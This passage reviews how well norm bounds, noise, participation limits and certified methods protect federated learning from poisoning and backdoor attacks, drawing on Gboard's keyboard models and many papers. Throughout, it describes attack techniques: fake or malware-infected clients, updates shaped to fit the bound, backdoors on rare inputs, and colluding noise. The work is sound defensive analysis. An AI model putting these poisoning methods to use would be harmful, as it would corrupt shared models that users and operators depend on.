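Xie and colleagues agree that hacking a large share of genuine phones is impractical, so their attacker adds fake ones. These can run on a laptop using Android emulators, programs that imitate a phone. Each extra fake phone costs very little, so the $25 estimate no longer applies.

Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out this kind of attack by assuming that the system already keeps out fake accounts. They argue that if an attacker can operate millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its attestation before it deploys federated learning. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) similarly say that emulated clients have to get past whatever checks the operator makes. They add that controlling 20% of a million clients would mean coordinating 200,000 hacked phones, which would be expensive and easy to detect.

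Mouri and colleagues propose a third kind of attacker. Malware infects many phones, and each one works out its own malicious update from its own data and the models it receives, without contacting the others. The paper cites Triada and Joker, two Android malware campaigns, as precedents. This approach removes the need to coordinate the phones, but the malware still has to spread to a large share of them and alter the training software without failing attestation. The precedents show that such malware exists, but not that it could reach 20% of a keyboard's users.

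The low ceilings seem reasonable for a large phone system with working attestation, but they would be a poor assumption for a system that anyone can join from a laptop. A norm bound can't make up for missing entry checks, because it limits each client's influence but not the number of clients.

An attacker's share of clients can also understate their share of updates. The synthetic devices in Google's Spanish training run took part about 115 times as often as an average phone. If hacked phones did the same, 0.01% of the phones would send about 1.1% of the updates, and the largest push over 6,000 rounds in the table above would rise from 0.6 × C to nearly 70 × C. Operators should estimate the attacker's share by counting updates rather than clients, and enforce participation limits where a hacked phone can't bypass them.

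### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks mostly assume far more attackers than Shejwalkar and colleagues do. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGraM*, include norm-bounding among 13 existing defences and describe it as widely used in practice. They simulate 500 clients, of which 10% are malicious and 10% take part in each round. They use three image datasets, each divided among the clients in three ways, from nearly even to very uneven.

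Their main comparison of attacker shares includes CRFL, a related method that limits the norm of the model itself, but not plain norm-bounding. On CIFAR10 with a moderately uneven split, CRFL's accuracy under one attack was 67.6% with 5% of clients malicious, 38.4% with 10% and 28.2% with 15%. The trimmed mean's accuracy fell less, from 70.4% to 57.5%. Like Shejwalkar and colleagues, Wu and colleagues report the highest accuracy a model reached, so the final models may have been less accurate. These results suggest that norm-based defences can deteriorate quickly somewhere between 5% and 10% malicious clients, even when the attacker doesn't use PoisonedFL.

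Wu and colleagues' own defence keeps one example of each class on the server, uses them to test how well each client's model separates the classes, and discards the worst 30% of models. It kept accuracy at 72% or more in the same comparison. But an attacker who knew the method reduced accuracy to 22.0% on CIFAR10 with a nearly even split, and accuracy recovered to 72.3% only when they added a trimmed mean to the defence. The server also needs access to each client's model, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

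Mouri and colleagues assume by default that 20% of clients are malicious, and on most tasks they divide the data evenly. Even their test with 50,000 clients, 500 in each round, keeps the 20% share. Their main comparison doesn't include plain norm-bounding, and the closest method in it is clipped clustering, which clips updates and then groups them by similarity. Their attack reduced that method's accuracy by 80 points on handwritten digits and 20 on clothing photographs.

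PoisonedFL did much less damage in Mouri and colleagues' tests than in the original experiments by Xie and colleagues. On clothing photographs with a trimmed mean, it lowered accuracy by 25 points, compared with 70 in the original. One likely reason is that Mouri and colleagues trained for 250 rounds on that task, while the attack works by accumulation and needs thousands. They also used a different network and only 40 clients, so the comparison can't confirm that shorter training was the cause. It does suggest that short training runs are safer, and that a benchmark of a few hundred rounds can make a defence look stronger than it would be in a long production run.

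Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, make a more extreme assumption, allowing up to half of the clients to be malicious. Their attack on clipping starts from an honest update and shifts each value in the direction opposite to its sign until the update's norm just reaches the bound, so the server has nothing to clip. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, complain that studies use such different datasets, data splits and attacks that it is hard to compare defences or judge their value in practice. A claim that an attack "breaks" norm-bounding is of little use without the share of malicious clients and the number of rounds.

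### Banks and hospitals

When a small group of organisations trains a model together, a single malicious participant is a large share of the group. One hospital in a group of 20 is 5% of the participants, about the level at which PoisonedFL broke the norm bound on CIFAR10. One in a group of six is 17%, which matches the main PoisonedFL experiments. The malicious participant also takes part in every round. A norm bound alone therefore can't be expected to protect a small group from a determined member.

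Shejwalkar and colleagues give other reasons for considering model poisoning impractical in this setting. The participants are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software, and anyone who hacked one of them would risk prosecution. They add that large data breaches tend to be short and only steal information, whereas a model poisoner has to stay inside the system and alter the training software. This argument is less reassuring when the target is valuable. Mouri and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that singled out industrial control systems, as an example of selective tampering. Xie and colleagues still agree that organisations are harder to attack, since they usually have to pass checks before joining.

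Data poisoning is more plausible, because a bank's customers or a hospital's patients might supply false data. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations that trained on whatever their users contributed, with the malicious users either spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. Neither arrangement noticeably affected accuracy, even with a plain average. When the malicious users were spread evenly, honest users outnumbered them in each organisation, and when they were concentrated, most organisations had none. That protection would be much weaker in a group of four to six hospitals, where a single affected member may hold a quarter of the data or more.

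## How well the bound holds against backdoors, with and without added noise

A norm bound reliably stops an attacker who has only one round to plant a backdoor. It can also stop a persistent attacker whose backdoor targets common inputs, because honest clients keep correcting the damage. It does not stop a persistent attacker who picks inputs that honest clients rarely have. In experiments, one malicious client among the 30 or 40 in each round was enough to plant such a backdoor.

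A few hacked phones among millions could not sustain such an attack, but a dishonest member of a small group easily could. Added noise raises the number of malicious updates an attacker needs, but with Google's keyboard settings, seven colluding phones in one round can shift the model as far as the noise typically does.

### The 2019 digit experiments

Sun and colleagues trained a small network on digits written by 3,383 people, with about 100 images from each. Every round used 30 clients. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s and everyone else's 7s correctly. The main tests targeted 30 writers, with about 300 images of 7s between them.

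Without a defence, the backdoor's success depended heavily on how often the attacker took part. The researchers compared one malicious client in every round (3.3% of clients) with one every ten rounds (0.33%), and concluded that the attack gets weaker once the malicious share falls below 1%. Attacking on a schedule or at random made little difference. Targeting more writers made the backdoor harder to plant, partly because honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same handwriting.

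They then tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10 against one attacker in every round, who knew the bound and trained the backdoor to fit within it. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. Naseri and colleagues summarise that result as a fall in the backdoor's success from 89% to 5%. Accuracy held up because 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds, so the server clipped few of them. The bound limited the attacker to moving the model by at most 3/30, or 0.1, per round.

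A bound of 5 weakened the attack but did not stop it. Adding a little random noise to every parameter weakened it further without hurting the model much. The amount of noise is unclear because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance, while a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 means a standard deviation of about 0.16, roughly six times as much noise, so the published code is worth checking before reusing the setting.

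Sun and colleagues wrote that norm-bounding "may be a valid defense for current backdoor attacks", but warned that an attacker might do better by tailoring an update to the bound or by planning over several rounds.

### Why rare inputs are easier to attack

The targeted 7s were hard to backdoor because they look much like other 7s, and honest clients had plenty of 7s with the right label. A backdoor on unusual inputs is easier because it can need a smaller change to the model, and honest clients' updates do less to undo it.

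The size of the change follows from a short piece of algebra in *Attack of the Tails*, by Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, which replied directly to Sun and colleagues. Suppose the attacker alters one layer of a network so that its output for a backdoor input shifts by 1, while its output for some ordinary input stays the same. The weights then have to change by at least

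1 / (distance between the two inputs, as that layer receives them)

If the inputs are 0.1 apart, the change must have length at least 10. Sun and colleagues' bound of 3 limits the change to 0.1 per round, so this would take at least 100 rounds. If the inputs are 10 apart, a change of length 0.1 may be enough, which could be made in one round.

The paper also proves that a small backdoor exists whenever small changes to the inputs can fool the model. This theorem applies only when the layer receives at least as many numbers as there are examples on which the model's output must stay unchanged. Gboard's language models have 670 hidden units and learn from millions of people, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The lower limit above has no such condition.

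Correction by honest clients matters at least as much. In a simple model, the attacker pushes by p every round and honest clients undo a fraction r of the accumulated shift, which eventually settles at p/r. With p = 0.1 and honest clients undoing 10% per round, the shift never exceeds 1. If they undo only 0.1%, it reaches about 7 after 75 rounds and approaches 100 in the long run. The norm bound is the same in both cases because it controls only p, while r depends on the clients' data.

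### Persistent attackers

Wang and colleagues tested this with inputs that a model would normally get right but that rarely appear in its training data. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about a Greek film director as negative. One malicious client took part once every ten rounds, so it supplied 1% of all updates in the photograph and tweet tasks, which had 10 clients per round, and 0.33% in the digit task, which had 30.

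The server clipped updates to a norm of 2 for images and 1.5 for tweets. The backdoors got through on all three tasks, both when attackers wrote updates to fit the bound and when they only trained on false labels, although clipping slowed the second kind of attack. The paper reports success rates only in charts, so it doesn't give an exact figure for how much the bound helped. Training started from partly trained models, with 78% accuracy on photographs and 88% on digits, so the results are little evidence of how an attack would do in the early rounds.

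The researchers tested the role of honest data directly by giving honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels. The attack weakened as honest clients held more of these examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them.

Lycklama and colleagues compared backdoors on rare and common inputs under their adaptive bound of 1.5 times the median update length. Each round included one attacker among 30 clients for digits or 40 for photographs. The common inputs were ordinary 7s and green cars, and the rare ones were European-style 7s and Southwest planes.

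| Attack | Without a bound | With a bound |
|---|---|---|
| One round, common inputs | Succeeds, but honest clients undo it within a few rounds | Fails |
| One round, rare inputs | Succeeds, and lasts at least 200 rounds on digits | Fails |
| Every round, common inputs | Over 95% success on digits, over 80% on photographs | Below 10% throughout |
| Every round, rare inputs | Not the focus of the comparison | 50% after 75 rounds on digits, 500 on photographs |

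The one-round results are the strongest evidence for norm-bounding, since three different attacks designed around the bound all failed in a single round.

An attacker can also make common inputs rare by altering them. When Lycklama and colleagues added a small pixel pattern to common images, the backdoor's success rose by more than 85% on digits and 25% on photographs. Honest clients have no images with that pattern, so their updates don't correct the model's response to it. The attacker must then be able to add the pattern to the inputs it wants the model to get wrong, which is easy with an uploaded image and harder with text another person types.

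With enough attackers per round, the bound fails even on common inputs without a pattern. On digits, attack success was close to zero when up to 6.6% of the clients in a round were malicious and above 50% when 26.7% were. On photographs, it was low with up to 5% malicious and passed 50% when half the clients were malicious. As the malicious share grew, attackers who only trained on false labels did nearly as well as those who wrote the update directly. A suitable bound therefore removes much of the advantage an attacker gains by breaking into the software, but it can't prevent participants from influencing the model through their data.

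A tighter bound could offer only limited protection, because a model that can learn an honest minority's unusual handwriting from a few clients can also learn an attacker's. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a bound can't prevent these attacks without also stopping the model from learning less typical data.

### One or two malicious clients out of 20

*Hammer and Anvil* studied a small group of 20 clients, which shared the CIFAR10 photographs evenly and all took part in every round. The backdoor made the model assign any image with a certain pattern to a class the attacker chose. The paper counts an attack as successful if it works on more than half of these images.

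Against a norm bound, one malicious client achieved 90% or 99% backdoor accuracy, depending on the type of pattern, and two achieved 99.9%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was about 88%, so the operator would not have noticed the attack from the model's normal performance.

The paper's attackers are unusually well informed, since they see every honest update before sending their own. They didn't need that knowledge here because they only had to scale their updates to the known bound.

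In a separate test where eight of the 20 clients were malicious, the backdoor succeeded at every bound the researchers tried. Tighter bounds delayed it and lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 20%. That many malicious clients is an extreme case, but the result with one malicious client applies fairly directly to a group of 20 banks in which one is dishonest. Such a group shouldn't rely on a norm bound to keep out backdoors.

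### How far these settings are from a large deployment

In all the experiments where an attack defeats the bound, the attacker sends a much larger share of the updates than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical when the clients are phones.

| Setting | Clients per round | Malicious share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 30 | 0.33% or 3.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, tests of defences | 10 or 30 | 0.33% or 1% |
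| Lycklama and colleagues, one attacker | 30 or 40 | 2.5% or 3.3% |
| *Hammer and Anvil* | 20 | 5% to 40% |
| Practical ceiling for data poisoning | 6,500 in Gboard | 0.1% |
| Practical ceiling for model poisoning | 6,500 in Gboard | 0.01% |

Because production training can last much longer than experiments, the largest total push over a whole run is a better basis for comparison than the attackers' share of clients alone. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, backdoors on rare inputs reached 50% success after a push of at most 75/30 = 2.5 × C on digits and 500/40 = 12.5 × C on photographs. Over 6,000 rounds, model poisoners at the 0.01% ceiling can push up to 0.6 × C, which is less than either figure, but data poisoners at 0.1% can push up to 6 × C, which is more than the digit backdoor needed.

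This is only a rough guide, because a slow attack gives honest clients longer to correct the model, and poisoned data rarely produces an update that points entirely in the attacker's direction. But Google's memorisation test suggests that the danger is real. Each phrase that its Spanish keyboard model learned from sixteen devices came from about 0.046% of the updates, which together pushed the model by only 0.9 × C before counting the server's momentum.

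Wang and colleagues also tried attackers who appeared as rarely as once every 100 rounds, which is 0.1% of updates if a round has 10 clients. The backdoor still took hold gradually if training ran long enough. They don't report using a norm bound in that test, so it isn't evidence of how well the bound works.

In a large phone system with working attestation, a norm bound seems to make it very difficult to insert backdoors by model poisoning, but to leave backdoors on rare inputs possible through data poisoning. Lycklama and colleagues reach a similar but more confident conclusion. They estimate that a persistent attack would require more than 1% of clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in the largest systems. The Spanish phrases suggest that the easiest targets would require less than 1%.

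### What noise adds in one round

Noise helps by making the attacker's small, steady push harder to distinguish from chance. Xu and colleagues' keyboard models show the scale. With C = 5 and 6,500 phones per round, one clipped update moves the average by at most

5 / 6,500 = 0.00077

The noise multiplier is 7, so the noise in each parameter of the average has a standard deviation of

7 × 5 / 6,500 = 0.0054

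The noise has the same standard deviation in any direction the attacker chooses, not just along single parameters, so in one round that standard deviation is seven times the largest change a single phone can make. This ratio is z for any C and n, because both quantities are proportional to C/n.

A few colluding phones can match the noise, because their updates add up while the server adds noise only once per round. If seven phones send the same update at the maximum allowed norm, their combined update is as large as the typical noise, and with twenty-one phones it is three times as large.

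Repetition works too, but more slowly. If the noise were independent in each round, it would partly cancel, and after T rounds its total would have grown by a factor of only √T. The attackers' pushes grow in proportion to the number of malicious updates. To match the noise over a whole run, they need about

z × √T malicious updates

In a run of 2,000 rounds with z = 7, the combined push of about 310 malicious updates would equal the typical noise. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, they would send about 1,300 updates, so their combined push would be four times the typical noise. It would still be only 0.2 × C, far below the 2.5 × C in the digit experiment. Against that attacker, the small size of the total push protects more than the noise does.

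The noise that Xu and colleagues use in Gboard is correlated across rounds, so only the one-round figures apply to it directly. This noise partly cancels out over time, so a persistent attacker probably needs fewer updates than this calculation suggests.

Differential privacy gives a more formal version of the same argument. Suppose that training without a certain client would produce a backdoored model with probability 0.1%. Google's Brazilian model has a guarantee of ε = 0.994, so adding that client can raise the probability to at most 0.27%, plus the small allowance δ. With ten colluding clients, the probability can grow by a factor of e^9.94, or about 21,000, so the guarantee no longer limits it. The guarantee also doesn't cover a phone that skips the clipping.

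### Experiments with noise

Naseri and colleagues tested these defences in simulations with 2,400 clients, 24 of them in each round, and one attacker. The backdoor's success rate on digits fell from 88% without a defence to 37% with a norm bound, 16% with a bound and a little noise, and 6% with full differential privacy at ε = 3. However, full differential privacy reduced the model's accuracy much more than the bound alone did.

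The bound did much worse here than in the 2019 experiments, even though both used handwritten digits and one attacker. Differences in the bound, the round size or the task could explain the gap, so an operator should test the backdoors that matter for its own model instead of relying on a published success rate.

Wang and colleagues found that noise could suppress a backdoor on rare inputs, but it also harmed the people it was meant to protect. As they increased the noise, the model got worse at classifying photographs in general, and worse still at recognising Southwest planes as planes, because the noise obscures rare honest examples along with the attacker's.

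The trade-off is much harder in small rounds because there are fewer clients to dilute the noise. With 30 clients instead of 6,500, an operator would have to reduce the noise multiplier z from 7 to 0.03 to keep the noise in the averaged update at Gboard's level. The added noise would then be only 3% of the largest update one client can send. Noise is therefore a practical defence against a lone attacker in a huge round, but hardly practical in a round of 20 hospitals.

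### Limits on participation

An attacker who can take part only a few times can't send enough updates to overcome either the bound or the noise. Google limits participation with a timer on each phone, which makes the phone wait 24 to 144 hours before training the same model again. In the next-word models that Xu and colleagues report, phones that followed the timer contributed at most two to eight times, depending on the model. Eight updates at the norm bound shift the average by a total of 0.006, about the size of one round's noise.

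The timer's main benefit is that a phone can't take part in far more than its fair share of rounds, the way the synthetic devices in Google's 2020 test did. The later Spanish model trained for 1,900 rounds on an estimated 4.2 million phones, which contributed about 2.9 times each on average and three times at most. A phone that obeyed the timer therefore gained almost nothing by always being available. The limit was looser for US English, where the average was about 1.4 and the maximum seven.

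Participation limits don't help against a fixed share of malicious phones that each take part as often as everyone else. They are also hard to sustain when the population is small. With 6,500 phones per round and a million in total, each phone has to take part again within about 153 rounds on average.

The timer runs on the device, so someone who has replaced the phone's software can ignore it. The server can't easily do the timing instead, because it would have to recognise returning phones, and Google designed the system to let them take part anonymously.

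### Noise that clients add themselves

In some systems each client adds noise to its own update, usually because users don't trust the server to do it. An attacker can leave the noise out of the updates it controls. Naseri and colleagues found that when only the honest clients added noise, the backdoor could become more successful than with no noise.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) shows that client-side noise can hide malicious updates from defences that look for unusual ones. In the attack, colluding clients disguise their updates with noise that looks genuine in each update but cancels out in the sum. With 30 of 120 clients in each round and 20% of them malicious, the backdoor succeeded 90.3% of the time on average across six defences. Attackers who added the required noise honestly averaged 57.5%, and those who skipped it averaged 51.9%.

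The paper is important for systems that combine client-side noise with outlier detection, but little of it applies to Gboard. Google's server adds the noise after clipping and summing the updates, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a system has no client-side noise for the attack to imitate. The share of malicious clients in their experiments was also at least 200 times the practical maximum for phones. When they lowered it to 5%, the attack became weaker and less consistent.

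An enforced norm bound would still limit these attackers, however they disguise their updates, but the bound C is hard to choose. Adding noise to each of the millions of parameters in an honest update greatly increases its norm, so the server has to set a loose bound, and the attackers can use the extra norm for their backdoor.

Li and colleagues also tested noise added by the server. Adding enough noise cut the backdoor's success from 99.9% to 42.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, barely better than guessing. This is the small-round problem again, since each round had only 30 clients, and the server's noise was added to noise that honest clients had already included.

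### Certified robustness

Experiments can show only that known attacks fail. Certified robustness requires a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. CRFL, a method from 2021, limits the norm of the whole model and uses smoothing, which roughly means taking a vote among randomly perturbed copies of the finished model. If the poisoned model is close enough to the one that training would have produced without the attack, votes among copies of each are likely to give the same prediction.

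The hard part is proving that the models stay close. Panda and colleagues argue that earlier analyses, including CRFL's, don't account for how small differences in early rounds compound later. Their own limit on the difference does, but it is far too large to be useful for a model the size of Gboard's.

Their defence, SparseFed, improves the limit by changing only the k entries of the model with the largest accumulated updates in each round. This replaces d, the number of parameters, with 2k in the formula. With d = 2.4 million, k = 10,000 and the same learning rates as before, the main factor falls from about 7 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^7, which is still too large to give a practical guarantee.

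Another approach trains many models on random groups of clients and takes a majority vote of their predictions. It works as long as more than half of the groups contain no attacker. If each group has 1% of the clients, the approach fails at around 70 malicious clients, however large the population is, and 70 is 0.002% of 4 million phones. An operator training across millions of phones can't currently get a certificate that covers even the low attacker shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues expect.

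### Pairing the bound with something else

The bound mostly fails against slow attacks, so the useful additions are those that remove a weak backdoor or prevent it from building up. The table compares four such additions that researchers have measured.

| Addition to the bound | Effect on the backdoor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A little noise (Naseri and colleagues) | Success falls from 37% to 16% | Slight loss of accuracy |
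| Changing only the largest entries (Panda and colleagues) | Success falls by over 97% on handwritten characters, compared with no defence | At most 1% of accuracy |
| Retraining on 2,000 clean images (*Hammer and Anvil*) | Success falls to 13–17% with one attacker in 20, and to 68% with four | About 4 points of accuracy |
| Retraining on 500 clean images (*Hammer and Anvil*) | Success falls below 50% in six of eight tests | 11 to 18 points of accuracy |

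SparseFed seems to offer the best trade-off for phones. The server picks the entries from the summed update, so it doesn't need to see individual clients' contributions. Panda and colleagues tested it with up to 100,000 simulated devices, 2% of them malicious. It works because a backdoor tends to need changes to entries that honest clients rarely change. An attacker who can plant the backdoor through entries that honest clients often change would be harder to stop.

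After federated training ends, the operator can retrain, or fine-tune, the model briefly on its own clean data, which tends to erase a weakly planted backdoor. Combined with a norm bound, retraining on 2,000 images worked against one or two malicious clients out of 20, but with eight, the backdoor still succeeded at least 84% of the time. Retraining also requires representative clean data, and operators often choose federated learning because such data is scarce.

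*Hammer and Anvil* recommends combining retraining with Krum instead. That combination kept the backdoor's success rate below 50% in every test, even with eight attackers. However, the model's accuracy was 70% to 76% after retraining on 2,000 images, compared with about 84% for the norm bound. The clients in those tests all had similar data, which suits Krum. When Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest planes to ten honest clients, Krum never selected an update from any of them.
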